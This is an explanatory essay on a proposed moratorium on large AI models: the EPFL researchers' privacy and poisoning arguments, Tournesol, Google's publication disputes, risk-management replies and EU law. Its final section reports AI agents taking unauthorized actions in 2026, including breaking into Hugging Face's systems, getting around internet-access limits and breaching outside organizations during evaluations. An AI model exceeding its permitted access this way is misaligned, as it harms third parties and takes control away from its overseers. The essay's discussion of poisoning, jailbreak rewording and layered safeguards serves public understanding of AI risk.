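There is no sign that YouTube or any other large platform has changed its recommendations because of Tournesol. The association's browser extension does add Tournesol's recommendations to users' YouTube home pages, but the *Solidago* paper acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect of this.

Hoang told VentureBeat that the main limitation was "by far" the lack of data, and that convincing large companies to use the scores would be "a huge challenge". YouTube's scale makes both problems harder. The company said in 2025 that people upload over 20 million videos a day, so it receives 35,000 videos in under three minutes. Tournesol can score only a tiny fraction of them, although a recommender could still use the scores to promote a small number of excellent videos. Big platforms will adopt a public voting rule when it suits them. In 2025, Meta began using the published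 algorithm behind X's Community Notes as the basis for its own notes.

Tournesol's data doesn't appear to have been used to train any widely used language model either, and the *Solidago* paper lists this use as future work. The main obstacle is the kind of data rather than the amount. OpenAI used people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Tournesol's users instead judge which videos deserve more viewers, and those judgments don't directly teach a chatbot how to answer a question. A developer would have to work from transcripts and guess which features of the videos people liked.

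The project was still online in 2026 but seemed to be developing slowly. The Tournesol Association's Chrome extension reached version 3.8.2 in April 2025. In May 2026, Tournesol's Firefox page still carried an appeal for "a very large panel of citizens", and the Solidago software remained available to download. In its early years, the association relied on volunteers, contributions from EPFL and free work by two technology firms, PolyConseil and Kleis, while it looked for money to hire developers. It is unclear who funds it now.

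If a large platform adopted the scores, Tournesol would probably attract far more contributors, but propagandists and marketers would also have far more to gain from manipulating it. Hoang and colleagues ask anyone who reuses the public comparisons to consider what contributors could gain by lying, because even a well-meaning company would remove the cap on each person's influence if it fed the comparisons into an ordinary average.

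## The call for a moratorium and the replies to it

Even if Tournesol works as its founders hope, collecting enough human judgments to train a large AI model will take years. El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted developers to stop deploying such models in the meantime.

### Three calls

El-Mhamdi and colleagues ended their 2023 revision with calls to regulators, scientists and developers. They asked regulators to presume that a large AI model breaks the law until a powerful, well-funded and independent agency has certified it. The relevant laws include the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and bans on discrimination. The presumption would hold "even when we fail to provide evidence for this law violation", since companies reveal so little that outsiders often can't gather evidence. They say mature industries, such as aircraft, drugs, food and cars, already work this way.

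In a footnote, they also ask legislators to require an ε much smaller than 1, which would give privacy certificates a definite standard. VaultGemma, with an ε of 2 for a single sequence, and the strictest of Google's keyboard models, with an ε of 0.994, would both fail it.

They want scientists to examine positive claims about safety and privacy more rigorously. In the 2022 version, they also asked universities and funders to favour security research in hiring, promotion and grants. The call for more rigorous examination is the easiest to justify, because many published defences have failed independent tests.

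The call to developers is far more drastic. In the 2022 version of the EPFL paper, they call for a moratorium with no end date, under which companies and public bodies alike would stop building, releasing and selling foundation models on a large scale. The moratorium also covers any other high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied data from users. Taken literally, that includes YouTube's recommendations and ad targeting. The better-known open letter of March 2023, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders, was much narrower. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and did not cover existing products.

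The calls are in some tension, because a certification agency would serve no purpose if the theorems meant that no large model could pass. Perhaps a model could pass by giving up some accuracy, but the researchers expect companies to refuse that sacrifice.

### The dispute with Google

The researchers' distrust of companies came partly from experience. El-Mhamdi's second affiliation delayed the paper. He was both an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google, according to Polytechnique Insights' *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*.

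According to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article from April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today, Google refused to let El-Mhamdi publish the paper in January 2022, and its reviewers asked for substantial changes. He wouldn't make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique. (The first version lists only that affiliation for him.) The Times adds that an executive presentation at Google later warned of similar privacy violations. El-Mhamdi resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons, and said the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded" its benefits.

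In the article, Google did not respond specifically to his account. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company used its principles and internal governance to share advances responsibly. The reviewers' comments aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers objected to the mathematics or to the message. They may have had good scientific objections, since the step from averages to language models is open to doubt. But a company that decides whether its employees may publish criticism of its products has a conflict of interest.

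Other Google researchers had similar complaints. In a 2020 article that the EPFL group cites, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that a senior manager had told researchers writing a paper on recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding the real challenges. The researchers then removed all references to Google products, including YouTube. Later that year, Google blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models and, according to the Times, pushed both of them out after further disputes.

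Accounts from Google and Microsoft bear on the paper's premise that companies racing for performance will neglect security. The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023) quotes an employee who tested Google's chatbot Bard shortly before its release and called it "a pathological liar". According to the Times, two reviewers recommended blocking the release, and their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation. She replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had also added risks to the document. A Microsoft executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to stop and worry about problems the company could fix later. None of these people were discussing poisoned data, but they faced the commercial pressure the paper describes.

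### What a theorem can't decide

Suppose a health chatbot answers a million questions a day and, because someone poisoned its training data, gives dangerous advice ten times. Suppose also that a mathematician proves no training method could have avoided this. To decide whether to shut the chatbot down, a health minister would still need to know what its users would otherwise have done, how often that would have gone wrong, and who would have been hurt. She would then have to make a value judgment about how to weigh the people the chatbot harms against the people it helps.

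The EPFL theorems prove that some error is unavoidable in the worst case. Anyone who uses them to justify a moratorium also has to argue that the resulting harm is serious in real models, that it outweighs the benefits, and that no milder measure would be enough. They also have to decide who should bear the burden while these questions are unsettled. People can accept the proofs and still disagree about all of this. Someone who thinks the theorems have little to do with chatbots might support a moratorium because companies won't say what data they use.

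### The case for managing the risk

Opponents of a moratorium can concede that large models will never be perfectly secure, because no complicated system is. Attackers regularly find flaws in web browsers and in the computers of banks and hospitals. People keep using these systems because engineers limit the damage by fixing flaws, watching for intruders, keeping backups and restricting what each program may do. On this view, developers should ask whether the risk that remains after all their defences is acceptable, given the benefits. Some error is expected, so the answer depends on how large the lower bound on error is and on the effects of the errors.

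Several weak safeguards can add up to a strong defence. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that the safeguards share, at least 2% will get through, however many safeguards with that weakness the developer adds. The safeguards should therefore be as different as possible. A filter on training text, a program that checks answers and a rule that a person must approve payments have little in common, so a trick that defeats one probably won't defeat the others.

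The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes roughly this position in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its catalogue of attacks and defences. Vassilev and colleagues agree with much of the EPFL group's argument, warning that defences have theoretical limits and that systems optimized only for accuracy tend to be less robust. They expect most organizations to have to choose between such properties, depending on the system's purpose. Vassilev said in 2024 that anyone who claims to have solved the theoretical problems of securing AI is "selling snake oil". But he and his co-authors conclude that organizations should manage the risk, for example by designing a system on the assumption that someone will succeed in manipulating the model inside it.

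The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also recognizes the value of layered safeguards, or "defence-in-depth". It acknowledges that people can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The report doesn't recommend particular policies, so neither side can claim its support on a moratorium. It describes a dilemma that both sides face, in which governments that act early may impose rules that don't work and those that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

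AI companies have written similar ideas into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities if its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls for a documented case that the company has reduced such risks to an acceptable level. However, these frameworks mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, not leaked emails or slanted answers about vaccines. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks.

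The companies also set their own thresholds and judge whether they have met them. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The EPFL group could fairly say that this gives careless competitors some influence over OpenAI's standards.

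In an abstract on the Google Research profile page *Reiner Critides*, Google staff argue that privacy protections are "not inherently at odds with utility" and can make products better if developers build them in from the start. This is true of many protections. A chatbot, for example, loses little usefulness by refusing to give out private phone numbers. But a formal privacy guarantee still greatly reduces accuracy. Google's VaultGemma, which has one, is far less accurate than ordinary models of its size.

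Opponents also point to what people would lose during a moratorium. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*, a critic of pauses named Kushwaha mentions benefits in healthcare, cybersecurity, climate science and education. He wants developers to build safety into every layer, from the data to deployment. He also warns that "if one player pauses research, another actor will continue". This is a good argument against a pause by one company, but a weaker one against a law that covers everyone who sells in a given market, including foreign developers.

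In 2023, El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubted that there was an AI race with China, whose government seemed to them to prioritize controlling these technologies over deploying them quickly. But Chinese companies have since released very large models with public parameters, including Kimi K2, and a moratorium could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### The burden of proof

The EPFL group replies that developers should have to prove their models comply with the law, rather than civil society having to prove that they don't. The comparison with other industries supports this, but it doesn't support a demand for perfect security. European and US regulators require that a failure which could destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than about once in a billion flight hours. Drug regulators approve medicines with known and occasionally fatal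 side effects if the benefits are greater. Both industries accept some risk, but before a product goes on sale, an independent agency decides whether its risk is acceptable.

Nobody could show today that a language model meets a standard like the one for aircraft. Random testing would take about three billion prompts without a failure, and would still not cover deliberate attacks. Aircraft engineers can avoid billions of hours of testing by calculating an aircraft's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but a large neural network has no parts that allow such a calculation.

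The EPFL group concludes that developers should wait until somebody can make large models safe. Another option is to set different standards for different uses. A model that helps people draft birthday invitations can be much less reliable than one that decides which patients a doctor sees first. The second approach seems more sensible for most uses, but it requires a regulator to know what people use a general-purpose chatbot for, which may include medical advice.

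Compulsory certification could also protect large companies from competition unless the agency made it affordable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a similar warning that big companies can use the demand for differential privacy to exclude smaller ones that lack the staff to provide it.

### Harm to people who never use the model

Weighing risks against benefits is harder to justify when they fall on different people. Someone who tells a chatbot about a colleague's illness gets an answer and can stop using the chatbot. The colleague gets nothing, may not know about the conversation, and can't withdraw from it.

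El-Mhamdi and colleagues give several examples of such harm. When researchers prompted GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, with "Two Muslims walk into", it went on to describe a massacre in a church. Prejudice of this kind can hurt Muslims who have never used a language model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar as an example of where online radicalization can lead. The genocide endangered Rohingya people whether or not they had social media accounts.

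A company that adds up benefits and harms across everyone can therefore find that its product does more good than harm, even if the same bystanders lose every time. This part of the reply is persuasive and doesn't depend on any theorem. But societies rarely ban an activity just because it endangers bystanders. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, and governments respond by requiring driving tests, vehicle inspections and insurance.

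Insurance works for cars because it is usually clear who hit whom. If an employer rejects a job applicant because of a rumour in a chatbot's answer, the applicant may never find out, and even if she does, she can't easily prove where the model learned it. That is a good reason to rely more on advance checks for AI models than for drivers, though not necessarily to ban the models.

### What European law requires

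The EU has adopted neither the moratorium nor the general presumption of guilt, but it places much of the burden of proof on developers. Italy came closest to a moratorium when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. The authority let it return four weeks later, after OpenAI had explained its use of personal data more fully and given Europeans a way to object to their data being used for training. These changes did not affect what the model had already memorized.

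The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed memorization in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. Ireland's authority had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued a few months earlier that language models store no personal data, because their parameters record only statistical relations between pieces of words. The Board did not accept this as a general rule. It told authorities to decide case by case, and set two conditions for calling a model anonymous:

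- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant too.

Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An attack that costs about $200 and yields people's phone numbers, like the one on ChatGPT in 2023, surely qualifies. Developers are expected to document how they chose and filtered their data and how well the model resisted attacks in tests. If they can't show that a model is anonymous, an authority may conclude that they have failed in their duty to demonstrate compliance. This part of the law is close to what the EPFL group wanted.

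The Board's test is less strict than differential privacy, which protects against every possible attacker. The Board mentions differential privacy as a relevant measure but doesn't set an ε. Its test is broader, though, because it covers anyone the data is about. If parents discuss their child's illness online, the test protects the child directly. Differential privacy would protect her only through her parents' records, and that protection would weaken as more people wrote about her.

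A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal. The GDPR applies to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for using the data. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that the processing be necessary and that people's rights not outweigh the interest. Authorities therefore have to weigh benefits against risks here too. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, authorities can fine it and, in some cases, order it to delete the model.

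The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, explicitly mentions data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including, where appropriate, through measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. Article 9 writes the risk-management approach into law by requiring developers to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Developers must establish that a system complies before they put it on the market, but for most kinds of high-risk system they do the assessment themselves. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had asked for an independent agency.

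These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

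Even then, Article 15 won't generally cover the systems that worry the EPFL group most. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk under the act. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out. A different law, the Digital Services Act, requires those platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, including manipulation through fake accounts, and to pay for independent audits.

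The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish a summary of the training data for each new model. They have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks, reduce what the act calls systemic risks, and protect them from cyberattacks. The articles that impose these duties do not mention poisoned training data, so the act's explicit duty on poisoning covers programs that sort job applications but generally not chatbots.

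### Pauses in 2026

AI companies did halt some of their work in 2026, but they did so because their agents had taken unauthorized actions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused further training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The EPFL theorems don't address unauthorized actions by agents,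 which can happen without a poisoner or a leaked secret, so the pauses are not evidence for the theorems. The companies also chose what to stop and for how long, and they mainly stopped training and tests, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted an end to large-scale deployment.
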